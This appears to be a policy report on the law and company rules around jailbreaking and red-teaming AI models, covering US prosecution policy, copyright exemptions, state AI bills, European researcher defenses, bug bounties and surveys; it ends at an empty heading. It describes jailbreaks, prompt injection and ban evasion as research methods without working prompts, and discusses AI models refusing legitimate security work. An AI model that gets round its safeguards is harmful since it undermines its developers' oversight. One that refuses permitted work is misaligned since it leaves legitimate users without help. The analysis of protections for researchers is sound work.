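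Another part of the policy could help AI testers more, because it also covers people who are not researchers. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration divides the system into areas and the person knowingly entered a forbidden one. A division that exists only in a contract isn't enough. The Department has therefore answered, for its own cases, the question that the Supreme Court left open. It also treats permission as ended once the owner has clearly revoked it in writing and the person has received and understood the message. A tester who opens a new account after such a letter is in a much worse position than one who has only broken the usage policy. An automated suspension notice may not be clear enough to count.

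Together, *Van Buren* and the policy make a federal prosecution unlikely for someone who only talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still prosecute under their own computer crime laws. A defendant also cannot ask a judge to enforce the policy, because by its own terms it does not "create a right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law." *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, quotes this passage. The Department could also revoke the policy at any time without asking Congress.

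The Justice Department had not withdrawn its policy on good-faith security research by August 2026, when Disclose.io was still quoting the instruction that prosecutors "should decline prosecution" in such cases. The policy has therefore survived a change of administration. The Department has also shown some interest in going further. In 2024 it supported legal protection for AI research in a letter to the Copyright Office, and later that year it announced that it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws, according to Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Ilona Cohen warned in 2026 that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, which suggests that no clear extension had followed.

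The word "security" causes the difficulty, because AI researchers also test for problems that may not be security flaws. Geiger and Chopra list discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language, copyright infringement and fake sexual images of real people. A researcher who shows that a chatbot helps write malicious software can reasonably call that a security finding, but one who shows that it gives worse medical advice to women probably can't, even if her methods were gentler and her discovery more important. She would have to rely on the part of the policy about contracts and code, or on *Van Buren* itself.

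### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Encryption on a film disc is the typical example. Bypassing the measure breaks the law even if the person copies nothing. The owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act. An automated chatbot test can easily send 1,000 jailbreak prompts, so if a court treated each prompt as a separate act, the minimum damages would be $200,000.

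Researchers had reason to take the DMCA seriously. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues withdrew a paper on defeating digital watermarks in music after a letter from the recording industry raised the possibility of a DMCA claim. They sued for the right to publish, the industry said it did not intend to sue them, and they presented the paper that August. A court later dismissed their case. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, said that people had often used the DMCA to retaliate against security researchers and that this discouraged research (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*).

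Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can exempt particular activities from section 1201. Good-faith security research has an exemption, but only if the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device or has permission from the owner of the computer that runs the software. Most commercial chatbots run on the company's own servers, so the exemption helps an outside tester only where the company has already agreed to the test. Disclose.io points out that the exemption gives no defense under the CFAA. It also covers only the act of breaking a digital lock, not distributing a tool for doing so.

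In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on generative AI. Other supporters wanted it to be broad. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records a meeting in which the council and a group of academics, including Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, asked the Copyright Office to protect good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety." That would have covered discrimination and the other flaws that the Justice Department's definition misses.

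The U.S. Copyright Office heard both sides in April 2024. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council sent speakers, as did the licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray copy protection and a coalition of copyright owners, according to the transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). Opponents said supporters had not identified any lock on a generative AI model that the exemption would let researchers break. They also called the request too broad, said it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record," and objected to what they saw as a late attempt to stretch the security exemption to AI, Reed (2024) reported.

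The first of these objections was hard to answer. A tester who rephrases a request until the chatbot complies has not decrypted anything or gained access to the model's code, and an exemption for breaking digital locks does not apply if she hasn't broken one.

The Office largely accepted this reasoning in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office refused the exemption because section 1201 did not reach the activities researchers described. According to Geiger and Chopra, the Office took the view that three common practices do not, by themselves, violate section 1201: using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards, opening new accounts after a ban, and evading limits on how many requests a user may send in a given time. Geiger had represented the Hacking Policy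 Council, which had lobbied for this clarification, so it isn't surprising that the two presented the denial as good news. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was less positive because the ruling gave researchers less protection than they had requested.

For most jailbreaks, the Office's refusal probably helped testers more than a narrow exemption would have. An exemption has conditions and lasts three years, while a conclusion that the law doesn't apply needs no renewal. But the Office's opinion doesn't bind judges, and companies can still make claims under section 1201, as one did two months later. The opinion also covers only that section. The Office regards opening a new account after a ban as harmless under copyright law, but doing so may be the most dangerous thing a tester can do under the CFAA if the company has told her in writing to stay away.

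Some research also remains exposed to liability under section 1201. A researcher who buys a phone containing an encrypted AI model may legally decrypt the model to look for security flaws. Geiger and Chopra think she probably breaks the law if she decrypts the same model in the same way to find out whether it discriminates by accent.

The next round began in June 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's newsletter, reported then that advocates could argue for the AI exemption again. Four groups of petitioners, including the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, asked the Copyright Office to renew the existing security exemption, according to the newsletter's September issue. They appear to have succeeded, since the Office announced on October 28 that it would recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth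 Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The last round of comments should close on March 22. Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research into discrimination or accuracy will need to show that a digital lock actually blocks the research, which supporters failed to do in 2024.

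### State AI laws and refusals by providers

States have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. Disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each enacted one of them by August 2026. The bills require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and, usually, report serious incidents. They create no offenses or liability for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for good-faith security research. California must run a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but it gives people who use the channel no special protection for the testing that uncovered the problem.

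Disclose.io worries about a less direct effect, that developers' promises to regulators could lead AI models to refuse legitimate security work. Security professionals increasingly use these models. A consultant might ask one to sort through the results of a scan that a hospital hired her to perform, and that request can look very much like an attacker's. If the developer has promised a state regulator to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, refusing her is the safe choice for the developer, because a refusal risks annoying one customer, while helping the wrong person might breach its own safety plan.

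A developer's safety plan can affect authorized testing even though no authorized test comes near the harm the bills cover. Michigan's bill concerns events that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and California's law and those modeled on it start at more than 50 people or the same amount of money. But a developer can't wait until 50 people are hurt before it applies its safety plan, so it has to restrict abilities that might lead to such harm. The ability to find a weakness in a hospital's network, for example, is useful to both the consultant and the attacker.

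Disclose.io describes this as an inference and notes that AI companies were already refusing requests for offensive hacking before any of these laws existed. Without figures on refusals before and after a law took effect, nobody can tell how much the laws increase them. The mechanism is still plausible, and it affects people whom the CFAA does not threaten. A consultant with a signed contract from the hospital has no reason to fear prosecution, but she can still lose access to her AI tools. The AI company might also flag or close her account, which gives her a reason not to describe her work honestly to the model.

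Much depends on how a bill defines the attacks that developers must prevent. Michigan's definition includes any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not distinguish an attacker from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's family of laws covers only models that act without meaningful human supervision. A consultant who directs her own work while testing a hospital's network therefore falls outside it, but an automated scanning agent that runs overnight on the same network might not, if autonomy were the only criterion.

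Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack avoids both problems. The attack must corrupt data or a system, or make it unavailable, and the attacker must have gained access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization." The hospital gave permission, so the consultant's test isn't a cyberattack, whether she runs it by hand or leaves an agent to do it. A developer that follows the definition has no duty to stop her, but it may still refuse. A safe harbor would go further and forbid the developer to treat her work as misuse.

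A developer that sells one model nationwide will probably build one set of filters, so Connecticut's careful wording may change little while other states use looser terms. Disclose.io wants every state to copy that wording. It also wants each law to state that developers need not restrict, refuse or monitor security research on systems the user has permission to test. This statement would not change any legal duty, but a company's lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why the model had helped with such research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override some state laws on AI developers and could make the states' definitions irrelevant, but it has no provision for security research either.

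### Threats, lawsuits and prosecutions

Few public disputes about AI have involved someone who only jailbroke a model and reported it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and offered as evidence long passages of its own articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had obtained the passages with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking, and in 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed. The episode shows that a major developer was willing to describe prompting as hacking when that suited it, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a researcher who came forward to help.

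Microsoft went further against a group that sold access to its AI image generator. In a suit filed in Virginia in December 2024, it accused the group of using customers' stolen credentials and special software to get around its filters and make harmful images. Microsoft sued under both the CFAA and section 1201, although the Copyright Office had published its opinion on jailbreaking only two months before. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. If the group used stolen credentials, it had no permission to be in the system, so a judge could rule against it without deciding whether a legitimate customer's jailbreak counts as hacking.

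There are clearer examples of people getting into trouble for reporting ordinary security flaws. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a journalist at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, found that a Missouri state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. He told the state and delayed his story until officials had fixed the problem. Governor Mike Parson called him a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022. The Justice Department had not yet issued its federal policy, but the policy would have made no difference because the threat came from the state.

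In 2021, a German programmer solving a problem for a client found that software made by a company called Modern Solution contained a password to a database with details of about 700,000 online shoppers. After he reported it, the company went to the police, who searched his home and took his equipment. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 for unlawfully obtaining data, and a higher court upheld the fine that November. Anyone could have read the password in the program file, but the judges treated it as protection that he had overcome. A German tester who uses a well-chosen prompt to get hidden data out of a chatbot could hardly count on a more lenient reading of the law.

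These cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is. People who report a flaw and are simply thanked rarely make the news, and neither do people who receive a lawyer's letter and quietly give up. Nobody in the American examples went to prison or paid a fine, but researchers who know about Renaud's case know that he waited four months to find out whether the state would charge him.

### Statutory protection in Europe

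Some European countries have written into their criminal law protection for security researchers that defendants can rely on in court. NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting such researchers but leaves the decision to them, so protection varies considerably between countries.

| Country | What the researcher must do | Status |
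|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Have no intent to harm; take only the steps needed to confirm the flaw; send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours and a full report within 72; get the center's consent before publishing | In force since February 2023, with tighter deadlines since October 2024 |
| Portugal | Aim solely to improve security; seek no gain beyond normal pay; avoid disruption, phishing and malware; report at once; delete any data within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw | Adopted in December 2025, in force since April 2026 |
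| Germany | Under a 2024 draft: intend to find a flaw and report it, and take only the necessary steps | The draft lapsed after the government collapsed; the next coalition promised reform in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Under the plan described in May 2026: hold British nationality and a professional charter, only scan systems, and stop on finding a flaw | Promised for the National Security Bill |

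Under Belgium's law, researchers don't need the owner's permission, but in exchange they give up control over timing and publication. This arrangement suits someone who happens to find a single serious security flaw in a company's website. It would be awkward for an AI research team that tries thousands of prompts against several models, because the team may find dozens of weaknesses in a day and need weeks to work out which ones matter.

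Another of Portugal's conditions bars testers from earning more than their normal pay, which leaves some doubt about whether they could accept large rewards for finding flaws. The law also excludes social engineering, which ordinarily means tricking people into giving up secrets. A judge would have to decide whether that includes tricking a chatbot, often with the same techniques.

The Portuguese and Belgian laws protect people who look for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Like the American policy, they don't cover other flaws, such as a Portuguese researcher's finding that a hiring model rejects older applicants. Each law also applies only in its own country, so a Belgian who tests a chatbot running on servers in Virginia may be safe from Belgian prosecutors but still face a claim in the United States.

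Small drafting choices can undo much of the benefit of legal protection for researchers. In August 2026 *Policy Pulse* criticized a Latvian draft that judged researchers by the effects of their actions without considering their intent. Under such a rule, a careful tester could lose protection if a harmless-looking prompt crashed a system. Disclose.io suggested that harmful effects should only create a presumption of bad faith, which the researcher could rebut.

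The United Kingdom has taken longest to act. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorized access is a crime even if the person meant to help. RUSI, a defense research institute in London, reports that a formal review was announced in 2021, that a 2023 report by Sir Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defense, and that Vallance, by then a minister, rejected amendments in January 2025 because they might "inadvertently create a loophole." In December 2025 Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a defense for researchers who responsibly find and disclose flaws, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, placed the reform in the National Security Bill.

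The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the proposed defense, citing people briefed on the plan. It would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people held that accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. Testers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not check that it was real, although companies usually want proof before they fix anything. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act."

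The government fears that a broad defense would give criminals an excuse, and a spokesperson for the Home Office, the interior ministry, said it was still refining the proposal. Companies that want a wider defense reply that none of the countries with looser rules has reported trouble prosecuting criminals. Their list includes Germany, and the fine in Jülich makes it a less persuasive guide to what researchers can expect. For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' restraint, much as Americans do. One researcher who was concerned about having accessed a criminal's network said a senior police officer had told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers told The Record that they cannot get professional insurance based on that kind of assurance.

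The British plan would fit AI testing especially badly. Talking a chatbot past its safeguards isn't scanning, and a tester who had to stop at the first bad answer could not check whether the chatbot would give it again. Accredited researchers would also have to run every test themselves, and the government had not explained whether a test run by a researcher's AI agent would count.

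## What AI companies promise to people who test their models

Most people who test AI models are much more likely to face action from the company that runs the model than from prosecutors. The company wrote the contract, can read the conversations and can close an account without going to court.

Google's terms now explicitly forbid jailbreaking, along with prompt injection and "adversarial prompting," except within Google's own safety and bug testing programs, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A user who breaks the rule may lose their Google Account, so a tester who works from her everyday account risks losing her email as well as her access to the model. In guidance on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google explains that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, such as prompt injection. An automated filter may detect a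 jailbreak, but it cannot detect that the user intends to report it.

An account suspension can be expensive for a tester, though it costs the company almost nothing. Longpre and colleagues reported that Midjourney gave no refunds for suspended accounts, so losses quickly reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. In 2024 they reviewed seven developers and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because people can download those models and test them on their own computers, where no company can cut off their access. As a result, researchers may know most about the models they can test with the least risk to themselves.

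### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues drafted promises for companies to adopt. Under their legal safe harbor, a company would not sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would not bring claims against these researchers for breaking digital locks, and it would waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. It would also treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

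That authorization could matter more than the promise not to sue, because a prosecutor would find it much harder to argue that the access was unauthorized if the company had allowed it in advance. A promise not to sue does not by itself prevent that argument.

A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would restore any account it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

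To tell researchers from criminals who type the same prompts, an AI company could let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers in advance. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Each organization would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Alternatively, the company could decide afterward who is a researcher, through an appeals process with public criteria and outcomes.

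Advance approval gives a researcher more certainty, but an organization that is held responsible for misuse has good reason to reject people it doesn't know. A hobbyist who finds a flaw by accident would probably have to rely on an appeal, and she might have no account while she waited for a decision.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not have sole discretion over who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then had.

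OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere moved toward the proposal but stopped well short of adopting it in full. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models but made no explicit legal promise.

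### A standard report and a place to send it

A legal promise does little for a researcher who doesn't know what to report or to whom. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, tried to address this by proposing a standard flaw report, template legal wording, rewards for reporting a wider range of flaws, and a center to pass reports between companies. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarized the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

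The report would state which system was tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policies it violates. Naming the policies makes the report more self-incriminating, because the policy that a jailbroken model's answer violates is often the one that barred the researcher from asking for it.

The paper also recommends measuring how often the bad output appears. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, a researcher needs about 2,000 attempts to see it ten times. A company's misuse filters are much more likely to flag 2,000 forbidden prompts than one, so careful work puts the researcher's account at greater risk.

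The proposed legal wording presumes that the researcher is innocent. The company would commit not to take legal action against her unless there is evidence that she broke its rules for testing. A company with sole discretion could take legal action without such evidence.

Flaw bounties would extend the rewards many companies pay for security bugs to safety and trustworthiness problems. Longpre and Appel also want reporting systems that let a researcher stay anonymous while working with the company on the flaw, which an ordinary email address does not support. But a company that keeps logs might still identify her by searching them for the prompt she submitted.

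The Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that affect several developers. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a researcher may not know which products contain the model she tested. The center would pass her report to everyone who could help fix the problem. The form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built in 2026 already does part of this.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

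HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the standard promise from January 2026, covers good-faith testing of an AI system for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." The phrase "unintended outcome" extends protection beyond security, perhaps to tests of a hiring model that rejects older applicants. The statement also omits the word "solely," which the Justice Department uses in its policy on security researchers, so a tester who also hopes to publish a paper has less to worry about. But she must use her findings primarily to make the system or its users safer, so a researcher who studies discrimination would have to argue that fair treatment is a form of safety.

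The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported while the program is active. The second condition could cause trouble because it is unclear whether a paused program still counts as active. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of a security testing tool, counted 590 programs visible to its account and found that 135 had paused submissions. A tester should therefore check before she starts.

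A company that adopts the text considers good-faith research "authorized activity" and makes three undertakings:

- **Terms of service.** It exempts the research, "on a limited basis," from any terms that would interfere with it.
- **Legal action.** It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she got past technical measures that protect the system.
- **Claims by others.** If someone else takes legal action, it will make known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information.

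The company's promise not to report a tester is unusually useful to someone afraid of incriminating herself, because the company could otherwise easily forward her email to the police. The company still could not ignore a subpoena. It offers modest help if other people bring claims against her, since it would vouch for her but not pay her lawyer.

The statement doesn't mention account suspension. A tester could reasonably argue that a company can't close her account for breaking a rule it has waived. But she would have to argue this after an automated system had locked her out, and the statement gives her no right of appeal.

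HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith, including withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data and copying a model to build a competitor. Anyone unsure about a test should ask the company before running it.

HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterward. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. These principles are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they appear in the guidance rather than in the statement that companies adopt, and nobody is appointed to settle disputes.

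HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor. It is probably rarer than HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research, because companies must opt in to the AI version, while the older one is on by default for new programs. Even so, pwnkit found the older one in only 171 of the 590 programs (29%) four years after its launch.

### What the large developers offer

Anthropic uses HackerOne's platform but writes its own terms. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, the fields for HackerOne's two safe harbors are both blank. An older Anthropic program, which closed around the same time, had the safe harbor for security research. When Anthropic moved reporting to the new program, it seems to have replaced HackerOne's standard promise with a narrower one of its own.

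| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered | Out of scope, with a separate email address for reports |
| Legal promise | Testing is authorized; no lawsuit | Testing is authorized; no lawsuit | No legal action |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, under HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic, "in our sole determination" |
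| Accounts | Protection and appeals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publishing the flaw | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Not mentioned | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

Someone who finds a flaw in Anthropic's website can rely on fairly clear terms. The company presumes that people who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith. It promises not to reveal a researcher's name without her consent unless the law requires it, and to honor the version of the policy in force when she reported.

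Someone who finds a jailbreak is promised less protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" but invites people to email jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. Its legal promise covers vulnerabilities researched in accordance with the policy, so it may not protect people who accept that invitation. A lawsuit against them seems very unlikely, but Anthropic could easily remove the uncertainty with a single sentence.

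In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Claude Fable 5 model. Quartz (2026) reported that the announcement included a draft severity scale, which Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use or is easy to find. The announcement made no legal promise to people who submit jailbreaks.

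Another Anthropic channel lets people report jailbreaks without incriminating themselves, because they can pass on a stranger's post without having broken any rule. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company said it would accept reports of certain jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, provided they worked broadly and drew out information about biological threats.

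In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack must work at least half the time, so testers have to repeat it. OpenAI also accepts reports about ways to evade account bans, which might otherwise look like confessions to conduct that gets people banned again. According to SecurityWeek, the program runs on the Bugcrowd platform under the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions.

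That program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI handles the most serious ones through private campaigns. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five questions about biological dangers. Applicants had to pass vetting, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI says a later version for GPT-5.6 kept that requirement. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also commissions work from a network of outside testers it selects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

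These campaigns give testers the clear permission that independent researchers lack, but require them to keep quiet about what they find. A tester who found that OpenAI had left a dangerous jailbreak unfixed could not warn the public without breaking her agreement. That condition is reasonable for recipes that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to defend for evidence that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

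### Evaluators with rules of their own

Organizations that test models can set conditions too. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer. It treats the most serious jailbreaks, including those that work on almost any request, as security vulnerabilities. For other bad behavior, such as flattering users or encouraging delusions, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer, since there may be no quick fix and the public may benefit from knowing which products are safer.

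Transluce may also withhold advance notice from a developer that offers no reasonable safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a practical reason to protect testers, because those that don't may learn about their flaws only when the public does. The threat works only for an organization whose findings people will notice. Carrying it out could also harm the company's users, because publishing a serious jailbreak without warning would leave them exposed until engineers fixed it.

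The 60-day limit also conflicts with Anthropic's rule that researchers wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone. The bounty policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic does set deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. In November 2026 it cut them from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which might justify a longer wait, but not an indefinite one.

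### What a company cannot promise

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, although advance authorization would weaken a hacking case and the Justice Department's charging policy might prevent one. A promise also can't legalize a crime such as generating sexual images of children for a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to protect this kind of testing, probably by statute.

A company also cannot waive the rights of people whose data a model reveals. If a chatbot shows a tester a stranger's medical records, the stranger may have a claim against the tester, and perhaps a stronger one against the company. HackerOne tells companies that authorizing research may help them show that a tester's access was not a data breach they must report under some privacy laws. This gives companies a selfish reason to adopt a safe harbor, but it could also mean that the stranger never learns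 their records were exposed.

Other companies may also have legal claims against a tester. An AI agent may use a model from one company, run on a second company's servers and read email held by a third. A safe harbor from the first does not authorize attacks on the others. OpenAI requires people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to follow those tools' terms. GitHub, which hosts software projects, partly addresses this problem in its bug bounty program. Before it passes details of a report to another affected company, it gets that company's written commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with her written consent.

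### A jailbreak that works on two models

Suppose the tester from the earlier example finds that her method for getting Company A's chatbot to write malicious software also works on Company B's. Company A has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Company B has promised her nothing. It forbids jailbreaking outside its own testing program, and that program does not accept jailbreaks.

A's promise covers her tests on A's model, provided she reports them to A and keeps to the definition of good faith. Her tests on B's model breach B's terms, and A cannot change that. If B closes her account, A's offer to vouch for her will do little to help, because B has not taken her to court and does not need a judge's approval to close the account.

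Suppose her account with B is worth $10,000 to her because other projects depend on it. If she says nothing, there is a 3% chance that B will catch her and close the account. If she reports to B, the chance that it will close the account is 15%. Reporting to B adds 12% of $10,000, or $1,200, to her expected loss. If credit for the discovery is worth $500 to her, she will tell A and keep quiet about B. A will fix its model, but criminals who know the method can still use it on B's.

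She could avoid breaking B's terms by not trying the method on its model and only warning B that it might work. But companies receive many speculative reports, and Anthropic, for one, requires a working demonstration for its bounty. The warning might also reveal A's flaw before A has fixed it. Anthropic lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies and asks them to file a separate report with each, but it forbids them to disclose the original flaw to a third party without Anthropic's confirmation. If the same prompt works on both models, it is hard to describe one flaw without describing the other.

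A coordination center would let her stay out of B's system. She could send the method to A and to the center, which could pass it to B without her name. B's engineers could then try it on their own model, which they are always allowed to do. She would have admitted nothing to B, and B would get a tested method instead of a guess. If she had already tried it on B's model, the center could leave that out of its report, and her risk would stay at roughly 3%.

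This depends on A agreeing to share the details and on B trusting a report from someone it can't question. A coordination center could still get the warning to B without waiting for B to adopt a safe harbor.

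## Whether legal fear reduces reporting: the measured evidence

Legal protection can bring in more reports only if legal fear is holding some back. Most research on this concerns people who look for security flaws in ordinary software and devices, who face many of the same laws as AI testers. Surveys of them go back to at least 2016. There is much less evidence about AI itself.

### Fear before and after a discovery

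In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to study how people report software vulnerabilities. One of the working groups put a questionnaire online, and 414 security researchers answered it, about half of them in the United States. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* gives the results.

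The group asked researchers which reasons for hesitating came to mind when they considered reporting a vulnerability. Respondents could choose several, and the most common, chosen by 60%, was worry that someone might threaten them with legal action. Yet 92% usually reported their findings to the company or to an intermediary, and only 4% usually told nobody. Even if everyone in that 4% feared legal threats, more than nine in ten of the worried researchers usually disclosed what they found. The report's summary describes legal action as a reason they "might not work with a vendor," but the question was only about hesitation, and people who hesitate may still report.

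Slow or silent companies had a clearer effect. More than a quarter of respondents had published a vulnerability after a company missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Almost all expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the problem, but only 58% were told.

The group recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected most of them to have dealt with disclosure before. People who had given up on reporting had little reason to answer, so the 4% is probably too low.

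*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) examined an earlier stage, when researchers decide what to study. The team emailed 1,369 people who had written to mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 (8%) completed the survey. To avoid leading respondents, the team mixed legal worries with four other reasons for leaving a product alone, such as its being unpopular or the work taking too long. More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Strong agreement was 1.5 times as common for the legal reason as for the others.

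About half of respondents had feared legal action at some time, and just over half of those, roughly a quarter of all respondents, said the fear had made them change or abandon a project. About 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had faced a lawsuit. In written comments, people who had changed their plans most often said they had stopped working on the product. A few had kept a finished discovery to themselves, including one who "sat on a vuln for a decade," and several had released their findings anonymously.

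Together, the two surveys suggest that legal fear reduces reporting mainly by deterring the research that would have led to reports. A tester who decides not to examine a company's product has no finding to withhold, so she would not appear among NTIA's 4%. A promise that protects only reporting would not help her, because she needs to know before she starts that the testing is legally safe. The comparison is rough because the surveys reached different people and neither used a random sample.

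The answers were also inconsistent, so the percentages are less exact than they look. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. They may have understood "fear" and "concern" differently, or moved a slider carelessly.

### Asking companies for permission

A researcher can reduce the legal risk by getting the company's consent first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how often companies give this consent. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, emailed 75 companies that sell consumer electronics or software, asking in each email to test one product. If a company ignored the email, three of the four researchers sent a registered letter to its lawyers.

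The academic researchers received permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. These totals leave out 16 companies that never replied and may not have seen the request, and 6 where the exchange broke down, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over what the researchers published, and two required a nondisclosure agreement.

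The gap between academics and independents is large, but its cause is uncertain. There were only two people in each group, so personal reputation could explain some of it. The academics also wrote to more companies that already had a public policy on vulnerability reports (15 of 33, against 3 of 20 for the independents), and such companies seemed more willing to agree. Still, an independent researcher who asks for permission will probably get no answer. She might also regret asking, because a written refusal would be evidence that she knew the company objected.

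Three researchers who had agreed to send letters for the experiment dropped out, two of them because they worried that the companies would retaliate. Some of their projects depended on money from such companies.

### Newer evidence from people who were threatened

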